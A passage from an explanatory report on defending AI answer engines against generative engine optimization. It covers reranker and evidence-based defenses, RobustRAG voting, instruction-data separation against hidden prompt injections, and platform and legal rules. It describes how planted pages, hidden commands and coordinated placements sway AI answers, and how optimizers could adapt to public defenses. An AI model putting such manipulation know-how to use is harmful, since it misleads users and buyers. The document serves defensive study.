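*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reduction with a two-part defense called GEO Defender. The first part trains the reranker on sets of three pages: an original, its optimized copy, and another relevant page. Training pushes the copy below the other two and penalizes the reranker for changing their relative order. The second part is a written list of advice that the answering model receives with the pages. A language model edits the list over several rounds by comparing answers that the optimized page swayed with answers that it didn't. The list doesn't require access to the answering model's weights, so it also works with commercial models.

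The researchers tested it with ten pages per question, one of them optimized by one of seven methods. The reranker passed five to the model. The results for GPT-5.5 show what each part contributes:

| Defense | Answers using the optimized page | Use of other pages, compared with an unattacked answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed warning about manipulated sources | 36.4% | 71.7% |
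| Adjusted reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written advice only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both parts | 5.0% | 86.7% |

Across five models, the rate fell from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the use of other pages stayed at 94.12% of its normal level. The defense also worked against four optimization methods that the researchers had left out of its training. A perplexity filter had almost no effect. The fixed warning made GPT-5.5 use all sources less, including the other pages. For an operator who uses only one of the two parts, the reranker looks like the better choice.

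These figures can't be compared with those from Counter-GEO-Bench because the two studies define an attack differently. The optimized pages in GEO Defender's test stay faithful to the facts, and an attack succeeds whenever an answer uses one as a source. Counter-GEO-Bench treats a faithful rewrite as legitimate and counts blocking it as a false positive. If a drill maker moved its true torque figure to the top of its page, a defense that pushed the page down would be counted as correct in GEO Defender's test but as a mistake in Counter-GEO-Bench.

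Li and colleagues made this choice because the optimizer's page displaces others that may deserve the place more, which a fact check can't catch. But 6% seems too low to be fair. Half the pages in the test reach the model, so an average page has a 50% chance of being read before any rewriting. If the original page would have appeared in more than 6% of answers, the defense does more than cancel the advantage, and the publisher would have done better to leave a clumsy page unchanged. A neutral reranker would return the page to the original's position.

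Nestaas and colleagues also found it hard to separate manipulation from ordinary SEO. Standard SEO advice is to write pages that match what people search for. A shop that claims to "sell the best and cheapest smartphones" is following that advice, and an engine can't classify the claim as manipulation without checking whether it is true.

An optimizer could also test and revise content against the defense, because GEO Defender's code is public and builds on a small open reranker that anyone can run. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) raised this concern about language models that label pages for relevance, because outsiders can use the same or a similar model to copy the labels and then adapt their pages.

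### Checking claims against evidence

A detector that reads only the page has a limit that better training can't remove. Suppose two drill makers publish the same sentence about a laboratory test, and only one of them ran the test. Any system that sees just the text must give both the same score. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedGEO*, make this argument and test a reranker that also receives a file of evidence, such as product records, buyer reviews and entries in certification registries. It lowers a product's score for claims the file doesn't support:

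new score = old score − λ × (unsupported relevant claims ÷ most relevant claims on any page in the group)

If a drill page makes eight relevant claims, six of them unsupported, and the most detailed page in the group makes ten, the penalty is 0.6λ. The engine sets λ, which controls the weight of evidence relative to relevance.

The test used 50 shopping searches with five products each. With correct labels for every claim, the reranker reduced how often products with unsupported detail reached the top three from 65% to 43%. When the researchers added supporting evidence to the file without changing the text, the rate returned to 65%, so the reranker was penalizing the lack of evidence rather than the style. An average product would reach the top three out of five 60% of the time, so 43% is a moderate penalty.

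The hard part is labeling claims correctly. The researchers compared several automatic judges with human labels for 370 claims, and every judge failed a reliability standard set in advance. With the best local judge, the defense still kept at least 79% of the reduction and didn't wrongly demote any honest pages in the test, so the failure may matter less in practice than it sounds.

Missing evidence did more harm, raising wrongful demotion of honest pages by 31 percentage points when the researchers removed it from the files. This system can't tell an honest new drill maker with few reviews and no certificates from a dishonest one, much as TrustRank couldn't tell an unlinked newcomer from spam. Companies can also fake the evidence. Xia and colleagues cite Truly Organic, a US company that altered another firm's organic certificate and paid $1.7 million in a settlement.

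### Letting the sources vote

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, take a different approach that doesn't try to identify the bad page. Their system, RobustRAG, limits how much any page can influence the answer:

1. **Isolate.** Split the retrieved passages into small groups, or keep each one separate.
2. **Answer.** Have the model answer the question from each group alone.
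3. **Count.** Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one, at most once per answer.
4. **Combine.** Keep the keywords that pass a threshold and have the model write the final answer from those, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose someone asks for a drill's maximum torque and the engine retrieves ten pages. Seven give 60 newton-meters, two don't mention torque, and a planted page gives 90. The model reads each page separately, so "60" gets seven votes and "90" gets one. If an answer needs three votes to reach the final step, "90" is excluded. Adding false studies, praise or hidden commands to the planted page doesn't give it more than one vote.

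A second version works word by word. The model predicts the next word from each group separately, and the system averages the probabilities. Each probability is between 0 and 1, so with ten groups, one bad group can change any word's average by at most 0.1. If the correct next word leads by more than 0.2, one bad group can't erase that lead.

Because of this limit, Xiang and colleagues can prove for some questions that a given number of bad passages won't produce a wrong answer, whatever the passages say and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. The detectors can't offer such a guarantee. The researchers mostly considered one bad passage out of ten. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system, and the guarantee covered 38% of the questions. An attack might or might not succeed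 on the other questions it answered correctly. In practice, the defense cut the success rate of two known kinds of attack from over 90% to about 10%. The models tested were small or old, but the logic of the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's age.

The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber bad ones. The defense counts each passage separately, even when one party published several, and Liu and colleagues' $14 purchase showed that one party can cheaply publish the same claim on several sites. If four of those posts are among the ten drill pages, the false answer "90" gets four votes and passes the threshold, and with six it has a majority. Paid networks that publish the same claim through many accounts therefore undermine the assumption that honest passages will be in the majority.

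An engine could count all the pages from one interested party as a single source, but it would first have to identify which pages came from that party. This is seldom possible from the text alone, though the account-level signals in *GEOHunter* might help. A similar problem arises when ten honest sites repeat one press release.

Voting also fails when there are few sources. If only the drill maker's page explains TorqueLock, nine of the ten answers will be some form of "I don't know". The engine must then either rely on the maker's page or give no answer. A newcomer can also control the answers to such questions most easily, so this is where users most need the defense.

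Recommendations are harder to put to a vote than facts. Honest reviewers disagree about the best drill, and a good drill that only one careful tester has tried would lose to a famous one. The system also has to run the model once per group and again for the final answer, so ten pages read separately take 11 runs instead of one. Reading the pages separately also makes them harder to compare, and comparison is much of what a buyer wants. An AI evaluator can't use this defense on a single paper or résumé, because the author wrote every passage.

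*Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026), a newer study of brands slipped into informational articles, also discusses agreement between sources as one possible defense. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which presents a system with its own guarantee, describes an alternative called AstuteRAG. AstuteRAG first prompts the model for what it learned in training, then looks for conflicts between that and the retrieved pages. Using the model's memory should help with established facts. It can't help with a new product, such as a drill released last month, and it could repeat a bias from the training data.

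### Separating instructions from data

An engine can resist prompt injection by putting retrieved pages between reserved markers and deleting any imitations of those markers from the pages. The developer can then train the model on examples in which a page contains a command and the correct response ignores that command. Removing text that human visitors can't see also helps.

If a model is successfully trained to separate instructions from the web pages it reads, it treats a hidden order to always recommend one drill as page text and does not follow it. This matters most for shopping agents, which can spend the user's money. Because the training can fail, a shop can add a limit outside the model, such as asking the user to confirm every purchase. The limit still applies if the model follows a hidden order, but it makes the agent less convenient.

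Separation does not stop false claims or slanted descriptions, because the model is supposed to use the facts on a page, and "rated first by professional builders" looks like a fact. In Caville and colleagues' test on Claude Haiku 4.5, perfect separation would not have stopped most of the successful attacks, because they used false claims.

It also can't stop commands that arrive in the user's own message, such as those inserted by "Summarize with AI" buttons. The assistant could show the user the whole prompt before running it, or ask before saving to memory anything that came from a link.

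Current models only partly distinguish instructions from data, which is why ICML's hidden prompts could catch reviewers who relied on AI. A model that ignored every command in a document would fix this weakness, but hidden prompts would then no longer catch these reviewers.

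## Platform rules, disclosure and law

A ban on manipulation helps only if someone can identify who broke it. Google and Microsoft extended their rules for websites to AI answers in 2026, and a Chinese regulator has fined a GEO vendor. There is much less evidence that these measures have changed what answer engines recommend.

### What Google and Bing prohibit

Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. Here is how the rules apply to some things a drill maker might do:

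| What the drill maker does | Google's position |
|---|---|
| Hides white text on a white background to sway the engine | Bans it as hidden text |
| Publishes a separate page for every way of wording a question | Bans it if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers |
| Pays for an article that links to its site | Allows it if the link carries a "sponsored" or "nofollow" tag |
| Pays for an article that names the drill without a link | Has no specific rule, though the general ban may apply |
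| Arranges fake praise on blogs and forums | Bans spam posts, but its AI guide only discourages "inauthentic mentions" |

PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) lists inauthentic mentions, the subject of the last row, among the banned practices, but Google's policy page does not. In the guide to its AI features, Google says only that seeking such mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem".

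The rule on paid links was written when links were the main thing worth buying. It requires a tag that stops a paid link from raising a page's rank, but readers don't see the tag because it is in the page's code. A paid placement can influence an AI answer without a link, because the model processes the text.

Microsoft rewrote Bing's guidelines in February 2026 to cover its Copilot assistant as well as search. Bing had already banned prompt injection in one sentence, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*: "Do not add content on your webpages which attempts to perform prompt injection attacks". According to Search Engine Journal, the rewrite expanded that sentence into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation. The section on keyword stuffing also covers "artificially engineered language", meaning text designed to trigger citations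 or AI responses.

That second ban is hard to separate from Microsoft's own advice. The same guidelines recommend stating facts directly, keeping each page to one topic and putting essential information near the top to improve a page's chances of being used in an answer. A drill maker that moves its torque figure to the top is following that advice and also writing to get cited. Microsoft presumably objects only when the wording serves the model at the reader's expense, but deciding when that happens takes a lot of judgment.

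Google says it enforces its policies with automated systems and some human review. Neither its policy page nor Search Engine Journal's account of the Bing rules includes figures on sites penalized for manipulating AI answers. A Google penalty also does not remove a page from ChatGPT, which runs its own searches.

### Europe weakened one of Google's rules

Google's site reputation policy prohibits "parasite SEO", such as a casino advertisement on a trusted medical site. The policy exempts press-release services and sites built for user-generated content, so it does not target the posts on Reddit or Baijiahao that researchers have traced into AI answers. It is more relevant to paid articles on news sites.

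eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* reports that the European Commission opened a case on this policy on November 13, 2025, under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The Commission was concerned that Google was demoting news publishers for carrying content from commercial partners. Outlook Business' *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules in Europe After EU Antitrust Probe* reports that since August 30, 2026, Google's manual demotions under the policy no longer apply to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein).

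In those countries, Google may instead classify the section with the paid articles as separate from the rest of the site, so the casino page has to compete with other casino pages on its own merits. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), published by ITIF, a think tank critical of the Digital Markets Act, presents the change as a cost of the law. That may be right, but ranking the pages separately could also remove most of the advantage they get from the site's reputation, without punishing the publisher.

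The change lets researchers test whether the policy affects AI answers. Google can now penalize a paid article for readers in New York without penalizing it for readers in Paris. If the penalties had been keeping such articles out of Google's AI answers, citations to them should have risen in Europe after August 30 compared with the United States. GEO tracking companies may have stored enough answers to check this. The main obstacle is that Google discloses a penalty only to the site's owner.

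European consumer law deals with hidden advertising more directly. A 2005 EU directive bans promotion disguised as editorial content when a trader has paid for it. Since April 2025, Britain has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal that someone paid for them, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Both laws were written with human readers in mind, but a disguised advertisement on a public page is still one when an AI system also reads it.

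### China's campaign and a small fine

China requires advertising to be identifiable as advertising. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* (datayuan) cites an August 2024 enforcement guide that applies this requirement to the internet. An unlabeled placement that praises a drill could therefore be illegal even if every sentence is true. *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) argues that regulators can cover GEO by combining the labeling duty with existing rules on false publicity and unfair competition. Ge proposes judging each practice by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate.

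The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a four-month campaign against AI abuses on April 30, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). GMT8 Press's English version of the regulator's priorities lists malicious GEO marketing, forging authoritative data and tampering with training data as forms of data poisoning.

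The regulator's published totals cover every kind of AI abuse, including face-swapping and violent videos, and give no separate figure for GEO. Its July notice, *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), reports that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, 26,000 accounts and 6 million pieces of illegal content, and removed nine open datasets. For the second phase, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports 5.6 million pieces of content and 49,000 accounts. The second notice also describes seven types of cases, none of them about GEO, though the use of AI to run fake accounts is the closest.

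The totals measure what officials did, not whether manipulation fell. The little evidence on whether it fell isn't encouraging. In June, 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reported that the March television exposure had made the GEO trade better known, and that vendors who used to offer to make a model recommend a product now offered "source management" or a more accurate understanding of the brand. *GEOHunter* found no fall in the number of accounts posting placements each month. This doesn't prove that the campaign failed, because the trade might have grown faster without it.

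In October 2026, the market regulator in Shenzhen fined a small GEO vendor 50,000 yuan (about $7,300) for inventing rankings in bulk, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). That seems too little to deter a busy vendor. At the lowest reported package price of 3,600 yuan, the vendor that claimed on state television to have more than 200 clients would have taken in at least 720,000 yuan in a year, and the fine would be about 7% of that. The certainty of getting caught usually matters as much as the size of the penalty, but one fine is very little evidence of how likely vendors are to be caught.

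### What US rules reach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the 2024 rule against fake reviews. The rule bans reviews attributed to people who don't exist, including those written by a language model, and reviews by people who never used the product. A drill maker that posted CORE's invented buyer reviews on a shopping site would break the rule, whether it meant them for shoppers or AI models. The rule also bars a company from passing off a review site it controls as independent, so the maker couldn't set up a supposedly neutral site that ranks its own drill first.

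This rule is harder to apply to a typical placement, which is an article ranking several products rather than a customer's account of using one. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how the general ban on deceptive practices applies to endorsements, are more relevant. They call for clear disclosure of any payment that could affect how much weight consumers give an endorsement. If a drill maker pays a blogger for a favorable test, the article should disclose it. That probably holds even if the maker mainly wanted a machine to read the article, as long as people can read it too.

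The disclosure may still never reach the buyer. An answer engine could repeat the article's verdict without mentioning that the article was clearly marked as a paid partnership. The person choosing a drill then wouldn't know about the payment, even though the blogger and the drill maker had both disclosed it.

The guides' requirements are less clear when no consumer sees the original text, as with the data product that Time sells advertisers for AI systems to read. A regulator could argue that the real audience is the person who reads the AI answer, since the advertiser is paying to reach that person. This seems the sensible reading, but a company could dispute it because the guides were written for messages that consumers see.

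### Is GEO just ordinary marketing?

Microsoft treats GEO as a normal part of running a website. Its *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* describes GEO as understanding how content is used in AI answers. If GEO involves nothing more than that, governments don't need a law about it, just as they didn't need one about SEO.

In an article on the boundary between GEO "optimization" and "poisoning", Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue that honest GEO is lawful and that publishing the same information many times isn't illegal in itself. In their view, legality depends on whether the content is true, whether readers can recognize it as promotion, and whether it misleads consumers or harms fair competition. Chinese advertising and competition law already covers invented rankings and fake experts.

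They also point out that a case about an invented ranking doesn't necessarily require proof that an AI system repeated the ranking or that a buyer believed it. This is a practical advantage, because answers vary from one run to the next and researchers have struggled to trace a recommendation back to one article. A regulator would need evidence of such a link to show that a vendor had disrupted the engine itself. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi suggest establishing it with repeated tests over time, combined with publishing logs and unusual citation patterns.

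Existing law therefore looks adequate for false claims but is not enforced enough. It is less adequate for a campaign in which no article is false. A vendor might publish hundreds of articles about a drill's torque and none about its short battery life, until the answer engine's descriptions of the drill become lopsided. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi acknowledge that it is hard to decide when such a campaign becomes misleading, and hard to link it to the engine's answers.

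Removing an illegal article doesn't complete the correction, because copies and caches can keep the claim in circulation. Even if one AI answer leaves it out, that doesn't prove the claim is gone. The recommended response is to test the engine repeatedly and require clients and vendors to keep records of what they published, where and when.

### Labels that depend on honest sellers

Wen and colleagues argue that existing rules do not cover the answer itself. They want answer engines to label answers that payment may have shaped, and policymakers to extend disclosure rules like the FTC's to the engines.

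Engines often can't detect that a source was paid for. Wen and colleagues would therefore limit labels to sources with clear signals, such as affiliate links, sponsorship tags in a page's code and machine-readable funding information. The label would appear only if the model read the source or cited it for an important claim. Engines would set the threshold to avoid wrongly labeling unpaid pages, even if that meant missing some paid ones.

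An answer engine that relies on sponsorship tags to label paid content could miss most of it. Suppose it cites 100 paid articles about drills, of which 20 carry a tag and 80 come from ordinary-looking accounts that hide the payment. Every label it applies could be correct, yet it would still miss 80% of the paid articles. Readers might then assume the 80 unlabeled articles are independent.

Labels could also make concealment more profitable by reducing trust in advertisers who disclose. Wen and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosure lowers trust even when the content is true, and warn that companies that hide their motives can already outcompete those that advertise openly. They propose demoting sources that hide payments, but that requires finding those sources, which is the original problem.

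Defenders of labeling reply to critics that imperfect labels are a reason to label narrowly, not to leave all commercial influence hidden. That is a fair point, but the evidence of hidden payments has to come from somewhere other than the page. The client and the vendor know who paid, so they are the right parties to be required to keep records. Regulators can also order a few articles, as researchers did, to identify some of the accounts that take money. Where a public filing already names the sites that a government pays for, an answer engine could check its citations against that list.

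Wen and colleagues recommend experiments on how labels affect users' understanding and trust. No one has yet run these experiments on answer engines, so the benefit of these labels is still an assumption.

### Contestable answers and outside audits

Their second concern is contestability, or whether affected people can understand and challenge how an engine selected its recommendations. They suggest a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows alternative evidence from a separate search. They would also require companies to describe in general terms how they decide which sources are eligible and which get cited, without revealing details that would help manipulators.

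Citations don't show the pages that the engine left out, although critics say they already do this job. A second set of sources would show some of those pages, but ordinary users seldom open even the sources they have, so probably few would see them. It would be more useful to a drill maker that wants to know why its product is missing, or to a journalist checking a recommendation. If one vendor has published the same ranking through many accounts, the second set may also come from that vendor.

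Outside audits are the most practical of the proposals. An auditor would put a fixed set of questions to several engines, daily for two weeks and then weekly, and record which brands and websites appear and for how long. Wen and colleagues estimate that this would cost $50 to $300 through the engines' paid APIs. They also tried a small version with 30 questions, each worded two ways. On the Gemini models, the two wordings of every question produced different sets of cited websites, so an auditor who tests only one wording could easily mistake chance for manipulation.

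Because of that variation, an auditor needs roughly 390 independent answers before the change and 390 after it to reliably detect a rise in a brand's mention rate from 40% to 50%. Asking 30 questions a day for two weeks gives 420 answers. But repeated answers to the same question aren't fully independent, so a sound audit would need more questions.

An audit of this kind can show that a brand suddenly appears more often or that an engine relies heavily on a few websites, but not whether anyone paid for the change. It may also violate Google's spam policies, which prohibit automated queries to Search without permission, including those that check rankings. Programming interfaces avoid this problem, but their answers may differ from what users see on the engines' own websites. Wen and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers controlled access and publish combined figures on which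 sources are eligible. The companies under audit would have to agree to this unless a regulator required it.
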